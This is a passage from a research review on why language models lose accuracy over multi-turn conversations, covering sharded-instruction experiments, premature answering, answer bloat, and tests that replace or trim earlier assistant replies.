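The other two tasks give weaker support to the claim that larger models lose less. On tool choice, Qwen3 32B fell from 100% to 47%, a larger drop than for the 8B version, which ended at 89%, or the 4B version, which ended at 58%. On bookings, GPT-4o lost 14 points and Ministral 8B lost 12. Myung lists Qwen 32B among the larger models with smaller losses, which is true of the instruction task but not of tool choice. Myung also lists Gemma 3 27B, which isn't in the published results.

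Tool choice and bookings also have a ceiling problem. In the single-turn tool test, eight of the nine models scored 100% and the ninth scored 99%, so the scores are too close to show which model is strongest. One can say that a model with more parameters lost less, but not that a model with a better single-turn score did.

The multi-turn versions are harder by design because they add distractions and changes of mind. GPT-5 wrote every conversation in advance, including the earlier assistant replies on the instruction task. The other two tasks have no earlier assistant replies. The models therefore never read their own earlier replies, so Myung's results are evidence of how well they remember and sort what a user wrote, not of how well they recover from a bad first answer.

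Weaker models lose the most in tests where each turn adds to what the model has to get right. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports that, as constraints accumulated over ten turns, the accuracy of Qwen3 8B fell from 72% to 6% and that of the much larger gpt-oss-120b from 93% to 40%. These results are close to what would happen if each turn added one constraint and a model satisfied each one independently, with the same probability as on the first turn. After ten turns, the stronger model would then satisfy all of them 0.93^10 = 48% of the time, and the weaker one 0.72^10 = 4%. A small difference in single-turn skill therefore becomes a large one over ten turns, even if neither model has any particular trouble with conversations.

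Mistakes can build up in a similar way when a model edits its own earlier work. In *ChartEditBench* (2026), models revise a chart over five turns. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 2.46 to 1.97, and the score of InternVL3 1B, a much smaller model, fell from 1.62 to 1.09. *ChartEditBench* cites the relative drops, 20% and 33%, as evidence that weaker models decline disproportionately, but the absolute drops are almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.53 points.

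*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a test of conversations with children, also finds larger declines in weaker models. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B got worse on most measures as conversations went on, especially emotional support and setting boundaries. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed level or improved on several measures.

### Measuring decline turn by turn

Even the basic comparison between single-turn and multi-turn scores can be hard to interpret. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations with simulated users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians wrote the user messages and revised each conversation's list of criteria, such as naming a crisis line. The models satisfied 74.2% of the weighted criteria in single-turn conversations and 68.5% in multi-turn ones, most of which have three user messages.

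The single-turn and multi-turn conversations are different and have different criteria, and Rein and colleagues decline to attribute the gap to the number of turns. They give three possible causes: the multi-turn situations may be harder, their criteria may be more demanding, or the models' own earlier replies may interfere. The scores do not show which of these causes contributed to the gap.

Rein and colleagues tried to measure decline directly. Three clinicians rated each of 492 assistant replies on whether it was safe and whether it was fit to send. Their agreement on safety was about 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had reached 0.64 on the same conversations when checking the final reply against specific criteria. Rein and colleagues withdrew the turn-by-turn measure and based no results on it.

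This makes the medical scores less secure, since they depend on GPT-4o's judgment of every turn. Munnangi and Savage gave GPT-4o a physician's answer and explicit rules for each grade, which should make its task easier than an overall judgment of safety, but they left checking its grades against physicians' ratings to future work. Until that is done, a fall from 75 to 59 partly reflects the standard GPT-4o applies to follow-up answers.

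### Which version of the claim holds up

The strongest models often lose the most points, and this is most likely when the weaker models score near the floor or the later questions are hard for every model. Losses measured as a share of the single-turn score show no general pattern. The stronger models lost a larger share in the medical conversations, about the same share in the sharded experiment and a smaller share in the document-search test. Li and colleagues reran the sharded test on five models in 2026 and likewise found that single-turn rankings did not match rankings by loss. The result also depends on the kind of consistency being tested. Guo and colleagues found that larger models were best at keeping a right answer but lost the most when the right response was to keep choosing none of the options.

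Each model's results vary across tasks about as much as the studies' findings do. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 35% on patients' follow-up questions, lost 20% on chart editing and held roughly steady in conversations with children. Calling a model "good at multi-turn" therefore means little without naming the task.

The strongest models rarely fall behind the weak ones, even when they lose more points. The top three models in Laban and Hayashi's FULL condition were also the top three in SHARDED, and GPT-5 gave the best answers to the first and third medical questions. Models with closer scores do change places. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the correlation between single-turn and multi-turn rankings was 0.73, yet GLM-4 32B rose from sixth to first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. A single-turn score is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between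 a strong model and a weak one, but a poor one when both models are strong.

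## Answering before the task is fully stated

Laban and Hayashi attribute much of the loss in sharded conversations to models answering too early. In their account, the model gets an incomplete request, guesses the missing details, and builds a complete answer on those guesses. That answer stays in the conversation history, and when the real facts arrive, the model fits them around it instead of starting again.

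The calorie conversation goes through these steps one message at a time.

| Turn | What the user says | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the total calories in Andrew's pastries | Invents four pastries and a calorie count for each |
| 2 | Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls | Guesses 85 calories each, 17,000 in all |
| 3 | He also made 300 mini blueberry muffins | Guesses 120 calories each, 36,000 in all |
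| 4 | A mini pastry has a third of the calories of a regular one | Revises the invented pastries |
| 5 | A regular cinnamon roll has 600 calories | Calculates 200 per mini roll, 40,000 in all |
| 6 | A regular blueberry muffin has 450 calories | Calculates 150 per mini muffin and answers 45,000 |

By the last turn, the model has worked out both correct subtotals and only has to add them. Laban and Hayashi think the invented pastries made the conversation so complicated that the model lost track of the original request for a total. That is plausible, but the real facts replaced the guesses of 85 and 120 calories, and none of the invented figures appear in the last two replies. In both replies, the model calculates a subtotal only for the pastry the user has just mentioned, so it may simply have been answering the latest message. One conversation isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

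### What counts as an answer attempt

To study when models answer across many conversations, the researchers sorted replies into seven types adapted from earlier work by Christine Herlihy and colleagues, who had found that GPT-4 tends to answer directly even when a request is incomplete. The classifier counts a reply as an answer attempt if it gives a complete answer that could end the conversation. A clarification has to be one specific question in a reply of under 100 words. A long reply that ends with only a vague question counts as discussion.

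An answer attempt doesn't have to sound certain. The first reply in the calorie conversation lists its assumptions under a heading, but it still counts as an attempt, as do the five replies after it. Guesses stay in the assistant history even when they are labeled as assumptions.

### Early and late first attempts

Laban and Hayashi sorted conversations into five groups by how far along they were when the model first attempted an answer. They could do this only for Code and Math, because models usually answered in the first turn on the other four tasks. For two of those four, captions and summaries, the instructions required an answer in the first turn.

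| First answer attempt | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 | 36.0 | 41.1 | 17.6 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 32.7 |
| Middle fifth | 51.7 | 56.2 | 53.5 | 37.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 | 65.6 | 64.6 | 47.3 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 26.4 |

The average score more than doubles from the group with the earliest first attempts to the group with the latest. The researchers say this pattern holds for every model. All 15 models scored higher in the last group than in the first, but only 11 improved from each group to the next, and OLMo 2 lost 21 points between the fourth group and the last.

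Answering late also didn't always restore single-turn scores. GPT-4o's 90.4 is about the same as its average of 91 on the two tasks in FULL, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 94 in FULL and only 64 when it waited until the last fifth. Something other than answering early must account for much of Gemini's loss, unless the conversations in which it waited happened to have harder problems.

### Whether early answers cause the losses

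Throughout the timing analysis, the researchers grouped conversations by when the model happened to answer, which they didn't control, so the groups may contain different problems. They compared several runs of the same instruction when they studied reply length, but not when they studied timing. If models tend to wait on easier instructions, late answers will score higher even if waiting has no effect.

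The first messages could have a similar effect. "How much profit did Josh make?" obviously lacks numbers, so a model is likely to ask for them. It is more likely to start writing code when asked for a function that checks whether an account balance is ever below zero, because that request seems nearly complete. A first message that makes it obvious what is missing may therefore delay the answer and make the later facts easier to put together.

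Two other features of the analysis could make waiting look better than it is. First, models may wait more often on Math, where sharded scores are about ten points higher than on Code. But even comparing only Code with only Math would give a difference of about ten points, so this can't explain much of the 33-point gap. Second, a conversation in which the model never answers scores zero but has no first attempt, so its score is presumably left out of all five groups.

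The scoring rule favors models that answer early, because they get more tries and only the best one counts. Early answers still did much worse, which makes it harder to dismiss the timing result as an artifact.

Better evidence comes from getting models to wait before they answer. When Laban and Hayashi warned GPT-4o that more details might follow, its average score barely changed, although its Code score rose from 61 to 68 and its Actions score fell from 65 to 59. Training has had a larger effect. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model both for correct answers and for declining to answer when it doesn't yet have enough information. Premature answers became less common, and the result on the sharded benchmarks rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. This is the strongest evidence here that early answers cause some of the drop in multi-turn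 performance, but the training also rewarded solving the problems, which could account for part of the gain.

A model can sometimes correct an answer it gave too early. In a conversation from *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), Maria bakes six trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. Before the user mentions the donation, Qwen3.5 9B multiplies 72 muffins by $2 and answers $144. When the user mentions it, the model corrects its answer to $108. The early answer was incomplete but didn't rely on invented quantities or prices, so one new fact was enough to correct it.

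In that experiment, a small classifier reads the model's internal activity at each turn and estimates the chance that the task is still incomplete. If the estimate is 50% or more, the software instructs the model to ask a question. This happened on Maria's first two turns, but on the third the classifier estimated only 35% and the model answered. Depending on the model tested, between 68% and 100% of premature answers came on turns like this one, when the classifier failed to detect that the task was incomplete. The rest came when the model answered despite being instructed to ask.

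### Misjudging how much is missing

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found that models notice that they need more information but underestimate how much, which may lead them to answer early.

Their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, consists of problems in which a known number of facts, k, is missing. Suppose a model has to identify an animal that can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. In the worst case it has to ask whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers, so k is 3, although a shark can be identified from the gills alone. The model asks for one fact per turn and decides when to stop and answer. The researchers record whether the answer was right and, separately, whether the model had collected enough facts to determine it.

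The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped asking before they had enough information, and telling them how many facts were missing only slightly improved their choice of facts. When the researchers supplied all the missing facts on the logic problems, the models answered correctly, so their failures on these problems came from what they asked for and when they stopped asking.

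Models that asked a poor first question but kept looking for relevant facts ended up with enough information nearly as often as models that started with a good question. This differs from the account in which one mistake ruins the conversation, but a poor question leaves no wrong answer in the history.

### Early guessing as a reasonable choice

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that early answers are the underlying fault. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalize evasive replies, so when a detail is missing, it is reasonable for a model to assume what a typical user would want and give a provisional answer. The guess will often be right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues note that on MediQ, a test of medical questioning, one model gets 60% to 70% of cases right from the incomplete initial information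 alone.

According to Liu and colleagues, the trouble starts when the model guesses wrong and then misreads the user's reply. A user told "three hours" might reply only that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The user means this as a correction, but the model may take the lack of an objection as approval and build on its earlier answer.

They divide the model's task into intent inference, which is working out what the user wants, and task execution, which is doing it. In their formula, the chance of a given reply is a sum over everything the user might mean:

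P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

For example, a model that solves 90% of the problems it understands, but understands the user only half the time, succeeds 45% of the time, assuming it never gets a misunderstood problem right by luck. On that assumption, a model that scores 93 on complete requests and 49 in a sharded conversation has kept its full problem-solving ability and understands the user about 53% of the time.

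Under the formula, once the model has understood the user, the rest of the conversation no longer affects how well it does the task. Laban and Hayashi cast doubt on this with another experiment, in which they ended a sharded conversation with a message repeating everything the user had said. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same facts in a single message with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5 with the added message and 84.4 without the earlier conversation. The user's intent should have been about equally clear in both cases, yet both models did much worse with the old conversation in the history. Liu and colleagues could reply that the history makes the model misread even a clear request, but then the cause would be the old conversation rather than the user's vagueness.

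### Rewriting the request

Liu and colleagues tested their account by putting another language model, which they call a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and writes one complete request, phrased as if the user had written it, and the assistant answers that request.

The mediator follows a short list of rules and did not require retraining any model. To produce the rules, the researchers gave a language model pairs of examples, each matching a failed sharded conversation with a successful single-message version of the same task. They used five problems from each task and excluded these from the test. Under one rule, the mediator collects the facts the user gave and ignores the assistant's replies.

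They ran the four pass/fail tasks (Code, Database, Actions and Math) five times each. They put the shards in a logical order because they thought a shuffled order could itself make a problem confusing.

| Model | FULL | SHARDED | SHARDED with mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

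The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for all three models. It helped most on Actions, where every model gained at least 40 points, and least on Math, where gains ranged from 7.5 to 12.8 points. Runs of the same problem also became more alike. The published FULL average for GPT-5.2 is slightly too high, since its four task scores average 91.1, but this barely affects the comparison.

This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that misunderstood intent caused the low scores. The mediator gathers the facts in one place, states the request clearly and also keeps the assistant's old answers out of its input. If those old answers lowered the scores, removing them would help even if the model had understood the user perfectly.

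Liu and colleagues compared the mediator with two simpler aids on GPT-4o-mini. A plain summary of the conversation raised the score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, software that stores and retrieves facts from a conversation, raised it to 56.5. They conclude that remembering the facts isn't enough and that the model has to know how the user wants to apply them. However, a plain summary may also carry over the assistant's wrong guesses, which the mediator is told to ignore. A fairer test would give the assistant the rewritten request with and without its old replies in the history.

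The experiment also can't test Liu and colleagues' idea that models misunderstand people because each person expresses things in their own way. All the conversations come from one simulated user, instructed to be lazy and brief. The mediator may have learned the conventions of this test rather than how to understand different people, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users behave much alike.

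### Whether larger models can do better

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training alone can't solve the problem. If the user hasn't mentioned the melting, no model has that information, and a larger model only gets better at predicting what the average user means.

This is true of the early turns, but the sharded test doesn't require the model to answer then. By the last turn, the user has stated every fact, and models do almost as well as in FULL when they receive those facts as a list. A better model could also recognize that a fact is missing and wait for it. The abstention training improved results in this way, so training can help.

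Liu and colleagues' main evidence about scale is a reanalysis of the original sharded results, from which they report that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their single-turn performance. They seem to have misread the last column of Laban and Hayashi's main results table, which gives the share of performance each model kept, from 50.5% to 66.1%. The average loss was 39%. Liu and colleagues put the drop at about 30% in their own introduction, and the three models in their experiment lost 38%, 48% and 36%.

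Even with the corrected number, stronger models in the original experiment lost about as large a share as weaker ones. But the experiment covered only 15 models from one period, so it doesn't show that scale can never help, and the stronger models lost a smaller share in Handa and Azad's document-search test.

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini in FULL but five points lower in SHARDED, where it was ten points behind on Actions and 12 behind on Code. This fits the claim that strong single-turn models do badly in conversation. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the best score in both conditions, so a model can score high in FULL without falling behind in SHARDED.

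### Clues without earlier guesses

If early answers cause the problem, spreading facts over several turns should do little harm when the model hasn't guessed along the way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* with two guessing games, in which a model has to name a secret object or city from the answers to a series of questions. In one conversation, the clues are that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the answer is Bogor, Indonesia.

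The researchers tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. At each stage, a model read the clues either as a conversation or as a short summary in one message. Accuracy differed by less than one point on average between the two formats, and neither was consistently better. When guessing objects, Llama 3.1 8B scored two points higher with summaries, while the 70B version scored about 1.5 points lower.

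These games differ from the sharded tasks in several ways. Other models had written the questions and clues in advance, so the history contained none of the tested model's own wrong answers. A new clue narrows the list of possible cities but doesn't change a calculation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lack of complicated arithmetic may explain the result. The models were also right only 13% to 34% of the time, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The games show that spreading facts across several messages needn't lower accuracy, but they don't show whether the lower accuracy on sharded tasks comes from earlier guesses or from having to rework a solution.

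The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a model's confidence rises appropriately as clues accumulate. At each stage, they compared average confidence with accuracy. In the city game, Llama 3.1 70B was right about 19% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 66 percentage points. The error fell to 5 points when they asked the model whether the clues were sufficient to establish the answer and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence.

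Researchers also gave the models useless clues, such as that the city contains buildings. After one of these, the probability Qwen 2.5 72B gave that its answer was right rose from 52% to 67%. The probability Llama 3.1 70B gave that it had enough information fell from 14% to 3%. Asking about sufficiency worked less well for other models, with an error of 46 points for Qwen 2.5 72B in the object game. For some models, though, asking whether the clues are sufficient could be a better guide to when to answer than asking whether the answer is right.

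## Long replies and their effect on later turns

A long reply leaves more text in the assistant history for the model to reread at each later turn. Laban and Hayashi found that conversations with longer replies usually scored lower. There are at least three possible reasons. The length itself could lower scores by burying the user's facts in other text. The guesses in a long reply could lower scores instead, in which case a short wrong reply would also be harmful but a long reply without guesses would not. Or hard problems could make the model both write more and fail more often.

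### Reply length and scores

Laban and Hayashi compared each model only with itself on the same instruction, using its ten sharded conversations, because some tasks need longer replies than others, as a Python function does compared with a database query. For each conversation, they calculated the average number of characters the model wrote per turn. They then sorted the ten conversations into five pairs, from the shortest replies to the longest.

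| Task | Shortest | Short | Middle | Long | Longest | Change, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 52.3 | 48.9 | 46.9 | 42.5 | −12.8 |
| Database | 43.8 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 34.3 | 31.3 | −12.5 |
| Math | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 56.1 | −6.8 |
| Summary | 15.4 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 | −5.1 |
| Data-to-text | 25.0 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 21.8 | −3.2 |
| Actions | 41.5 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 50.8 | +9.3 |
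| Average | 40.7 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 38.6 | 35.6 | −5.1 |

On five of the six tasks, the shortest replies were associated with better scores. Actions is the exception, and the researchers don't explain why. An answer on that task can consist of several commands, so a very short reply may leave one out.

The average falls by only 5 points between the shortest and longest replies, or 8 without Actions, while the loss from FULL to SHARDED was about 26 points. The 5-point gap overstates what shorter replies could recover, because most conversations are not in the longest group. If length were the cause and every conversation did as well as the shortest group, the average would rise from about 39.2 to 40.7, recovering 1.5 of the 26 points. On Code, the same change would recover about 6 of the 22 points lost. These estimates cover only the range of lengths that each model produced on its own, so a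 model trained to write much less might gain more.

Every group contains the same instructions, so the pattern can't come from some instructions being harder than others. But two runs of the same instruction can still differ in difficulty, for example if the simulated user reveals the facts in a less helpful order in one of them.

Failure may also raise a conversation's average answer length, because the scoring rule ends conversations at the first correct answer. Failing ones continue into the later turns, where answers tend to be longer. This can't explain the one-third fall in scores on Summary, where almost no reply gets full marks and conversations run to the end.

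Short replies are also often a single question, so some of the benefit may come from waiting to answer rather than from writing less.

The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies 33% longer on average than the other models did. Laban and Hayashi suggest that this may be why the extra reasoning didn't help these models in conversation. But the longer replies did not go with a larger loss, although two models are not much evidence. o3 kept 64% of its FULL score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, compared with an average of 61% for all 15 models.

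### Answers that grow from turn to turn

Laban and Hayashi also measured the length of the answers without the surrounding explanation on Code, Database, Data-to-text and Summary. Answers in FULL and CONCAT were usually within 2% to 10% of each other. In SHARDED, the first attempt was about as long as a single-turn answer on three of the four tasks, but each later attempt was longer. The last attempts were 20% to 300% longer than the single-turn answers. The researchers call this answer bloat.

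Some growth is natural, since a program that meets four requirements usually needs more code than one that meets only the first. But by the end the requirements are the same as in FULL, so the added requirements can't explain why the answers grow longer than those in FULL. Laban and Hayashi think the model fails to remove material it added on a guess. For example, a program might still check for negative numbers after the user has said there are none.

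Even correct answers were longer in SHARDED than in FULL. Correct programs averaged 850 characters in SHARDED and 668 in FULL, a 27% increase, and correct database queries were 14% longer. The true differences may be larger, because models solved fewer problems in SHARDED, and those were presumably the easier ones with shorter solutions. The researchers take the extra length as a hint of lower quality. Longer programs do give the user more to read and maintain, but these all passed their tests.

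### Documents from the middle of a conversation

Models also neglect some of what the user supplies. On the Summary task, the user adds documents at each turn, and the model's citations show how often it uses the documents from each turn. Laban and Hayashi found that after two turns, 48% of citations pointed to documents from the first turn and 49% to documents from the second. After eight turns, 20% pointed to documents from the eighth turn but only 8% each to those from the second and third, compared with 12.5% per turn in an even split. Models cited documents from the first and last turns most, and stronger models generally showed less imbalance.

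Earlier research found the same pattern within single long messages, where models make better use of the beginning and end than of the middle. In a conversation, long replies could make the problem worse by putting more text between the user's messages. This effect is unlikely to matter much on this task, because the documents run to tens of thousands of tokens and the summaries are short by comparison. Neglect of the middle turns is probably a separate source of errors that shorter replies would not fix.

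### Replacing earlier replies with "Acknowledged"

Changing earlier replies while keeping everything else the same is a better test of whether those replies cause later failures than sorting conversations by length, which can't establish causation. Li and colleagues ran this test in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 14B, using 627 instructions from the six sharded tasks.

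They first ran each instruction in FULL and SHARDED at temperature 0 and graded only the final reply. From FULL to SHARDED, on a scale of 0 to 100, Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek 21.1 and Qwen 22.4. Grok had the best FULL score and the second-smallest loss, the opposite of what the strongest version of the claim predicts. Losses were fairly large for every model on Actions and Database, small on Summary, and more dependent on the model on Code and Math.

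The losses are not directly comparable with those in the original experiment, which used a different temperature, among other differences. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment and 19 in the new one, even though grading only the final reply should have made the new test harsher.

Li and colleagues then took the completed SHARDED conversations, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model generate the final reply again. The user's messages stayed the same. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, which suggests that the content of the earlier replies had lowered it. The gain of 2.7 points (0.027 on the paper's scale of 0 to 1) has a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.1 and is about a seventh of the average loss from FULL to SHARDED.

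The small average gain combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on Actions and fell by 13.3 on Code. Actions accounts for the entire overall gain, since the other five tasks lost about one point on average. Among the models, DeepSeek lost 14.9 points, while the other four gained about 7 on average, roughly 40% of what they had lost between FULL and SHARDED.

Li and colleagues do not establish why Code and DeepSeek did worse. On Code, the earlier replies contain the program so far, and without them the model has to write the whole program from requests scattered over several messages. DeepSeek may have needed its earlier replies more than the other models did, or it may have imitated the one-word replies that replaced them and written a final reply that was too short. In the second case, its drop in performance would not show that its earlier replies had been useful.

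On the pass/fail tasks, replacing the history turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since replies vary even at temperature 0. To check for this, the researchers took 40 Qwen conversations and had the model generate the last reply again with the history unchanged. Replacing the history scored 35.8 points higher than the rerun. The gain is so large because they chose conversations that had gone badly. It confirms that Qwen's earlier replies were harming those conversations, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a typical one.

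### Holding length constant

Replacing a long reply with one word removes its content and also shortens the history. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until the replacement had as many words as the original reply. If the harm came from length, this padding should have removed most of the gain from replacing the reply.

On 264 conversations, scores rose by 6.9 points with the short replacement and by 6.8 with the padded one, so the content of the earlier replies seems to matter more than their length.

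The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +4 points, so padding could still have a moderate effect. The researchers matched the number of space-separated words, but when they checked Qwen's conversations, they found that token counts differed substantially. One word repeated hundreds of times is also probably easier to ignore than a page of plausible but useless text. The gains are larger than the 2.7 points in the full experiment because the smaller sample contains a different mix of conversations, so 6.9 is not a better estimate of the overall effect.

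Evidence from coding conversations also suggests that length plays a small part. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025), the size of the final prompt barely predicted performance, with values of 0.015 when users asked for additions to a program and 0.017 when they asked for edits. When the researchers put the requests from three turns into one long message, models did worse than on the original single-turn task but much better than in the conversation.

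These controls test whether a long history does harm once it exists, not whether a model that writes at length makes more guesses. Laban and Hayashi suggest that it does, but they did not count the guesses in long and short replies.

### Editing one reply at a time

A conversation might go wrong because of one bad reply or because of several. Li and colleagues investigated this with a method they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", left everything before it unchanged, and replayed the user's later messages. The model wrote new replies to those messages, and the researchers graded the last one. They repeated this for each earlier reply.

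They used only conversations in which the model had succeeded in FULL and failed in SHARDED. For captions and summaries, the criterion was instead a score at least 10 points lower in SHARDED than in FULL. Of the 977 conversations that qualified, they chose up to eight for each combination of model and task, which gave 237 conversations and 1,440 usable edits.

The edits raised scores by 14.8 points on average. At least one edit helped in 151 of the conversations (64%), and more than one helped in two-thirds of those. Averaged over conversations, 32% of the edits helped, 58% changed nothing and 11% did harm. How far a reply was from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect of removing it, so a rule such as "delete the oldest replies" would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

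The choice of conversations inflates these figures. A failed conversation on a pass/fail task scores zero, so an edit can't lower its score. Each conversation also had about six edits, which gave it several chances to succeed by luck. If a plain rerun had a 10% chance of success, six independent reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. In the experiment, at least one edit turned failure into success in 48% of the pass/fail conversations.

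A control on 40 Qwen conversations gives a more trustworthy estimate. For each of 219 edits, the researchers compared the result with a rerun from the same point that kept the original reply. The edited versions scored 8.5 points higher on average, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4. They did better in 57 cases, the same in 127 and worse in 35. Removing a single reply can therefore raise scores by more than chance would explain, though this control covers only one fairly small model.

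Identifying a harmful reply before the conversation fails would be more useful. Li and colleagues looked for signs of such replies in Qwen's internal activity. Helpful edits generally changed this activity at later turns more than edits that made no difference, but no single measurement distinguished the two on every task they examined. The amount of the model's attention to a reply did not distinguish them either.

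### Earlier replies in real conversations

Sharded conversations always build towards one answer, while real ones often change subject. Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges and had four models, ranging from Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.2, reply to the user's later messages. Each model replied once with the full history and once with each of several shorter versions, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. One of the researchers checked 80 judgments and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

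Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text, and sometimes better. The summaries also made new replies about 25% shorter. Keeping only the latest exchange was often sufficient. Removing the assistant's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly, while removing the whole history lowered it a lot.

One conversation shows how a long reply can interfere with the next. A user asked why RMSProp, a method for training neural networks that makes smaller updates where recent ones have been large, helps. The user then asked whether it would slow training when the network was far from the right solution. With the full history, the model wrote 11,153 characters in eight points, six of which answered the first question again. With summaries in the history, it wrote 3,754 characters and answered the new question.

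In that main experiment, the earlier assistant replies came from the original chats. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b did better with no assistant replies in the history. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 4B still did better with the replies included.

The researchers also ran 103 sharded arithmetic problems. Removing the assistant's replies recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In some of the conversations that improved, the full history had contained an invented detail that the model carried from turn to turn. In others, the model had wrongly concluded that the problem was impossible and repeated its reasoning.

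To estimate how often such problems occur in ordinary use, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 check GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations. It flagged harmful material carried over from an earlier reply in 104 of 729 replies (14%), across 39% of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier task or assumption despite a new instruction. Reused code and repeated false facts were also common. In another example, Qwen3 4B wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, then copied them into the abstract the user asked for next.

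Huang and colleagues tested whether the length of the earlier replies caused the problem. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 reply again. The checker found no carried-over material in any of the new replies. The researchers conclude that the content of the earlier replies causes the problem.

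This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the replacement text contained nothing relevant to carry over. The checker also didn't assess whether the new replies were good. In one of them, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier "unrelated garbage text". A rerun with the original history would have shown how many of the errors disappeared by chance.

A system can't discard all its earlier replies, because many requests depend on them. Huang and colleagues found that 36% of later user messages made sense alone, but others did not. For example, a user who had asked for references wrote that the second one wasn't working. The model needs its list of references to know which one the user means, though it may not need anything else it wrote.

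The researchers trained a small classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the assistant's replies. It preserved more than 99% of GPT-5.2's full-history performance while using 87% of the tokens, a modest saving. The classifier was not very good at predicting when the history would help.

### More text for each correct fact

In the studies so far, long replies matter because they affect later turns. Length can also be part of the decline, if a model uses more words to convey the same information later in a conversation. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *KnowMT-Bench* with 801 questions on medicine, finance and law. They asked each question alone and then as the last question in a conversation of two to five turns, in which the model wrote its own earlier replies.

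Each question has a reference answer and a list of facts that a good reply must contain. One language model splits a reply into statements, and another checks them against the reference answer. These checks give the share of required facts that the reply covers and the share of its statements that the reference answer supports. The researchers also calculated tokens per correct fact. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for the question alone, and the second is for the same question after a conversation.

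| Model | Tokens per correct fact | Required facts covered (%) | Statements supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 226 to 255 | 41.9 to 42.6 | 32.2 to 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 280 to 303 | 57.4 to 55.4 | 24.3 to 24.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 324 to 438 | 41.4 to 41.1 | 23.9 to 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 339 to 444 | 49.0 to 48.9 | 21.0 to 15.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 367 to 544 | 34.3 to 36.3 | 20.9 to 16.2 |
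| QwQ 32B | 526 to 468 | 38.7 to 39.7 | 24.0 to 19.8 |

Of the 13 models, all but QwQ 32B used more tokens per correct fact after a conversation. The token counts are high partly because the researchers give a reply with no correct facts the highest number of tokens per fact found in any other reply.

Much of the decline that Chen and colleagues describe as a loss of factual ability was a loss of focus. Eight of the 13 models covered slightly more of the required facts after a conversation. Their combined score for factuality fell mostly because they added statements that the reference answer didn't support. For many models, few of these additions were wrong. The share of DeepSeek-V3's statements that contradicted the reference answer, for example, rose only from 3.9% to 4.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did cover fewer facts and contradict the reference answer more often.

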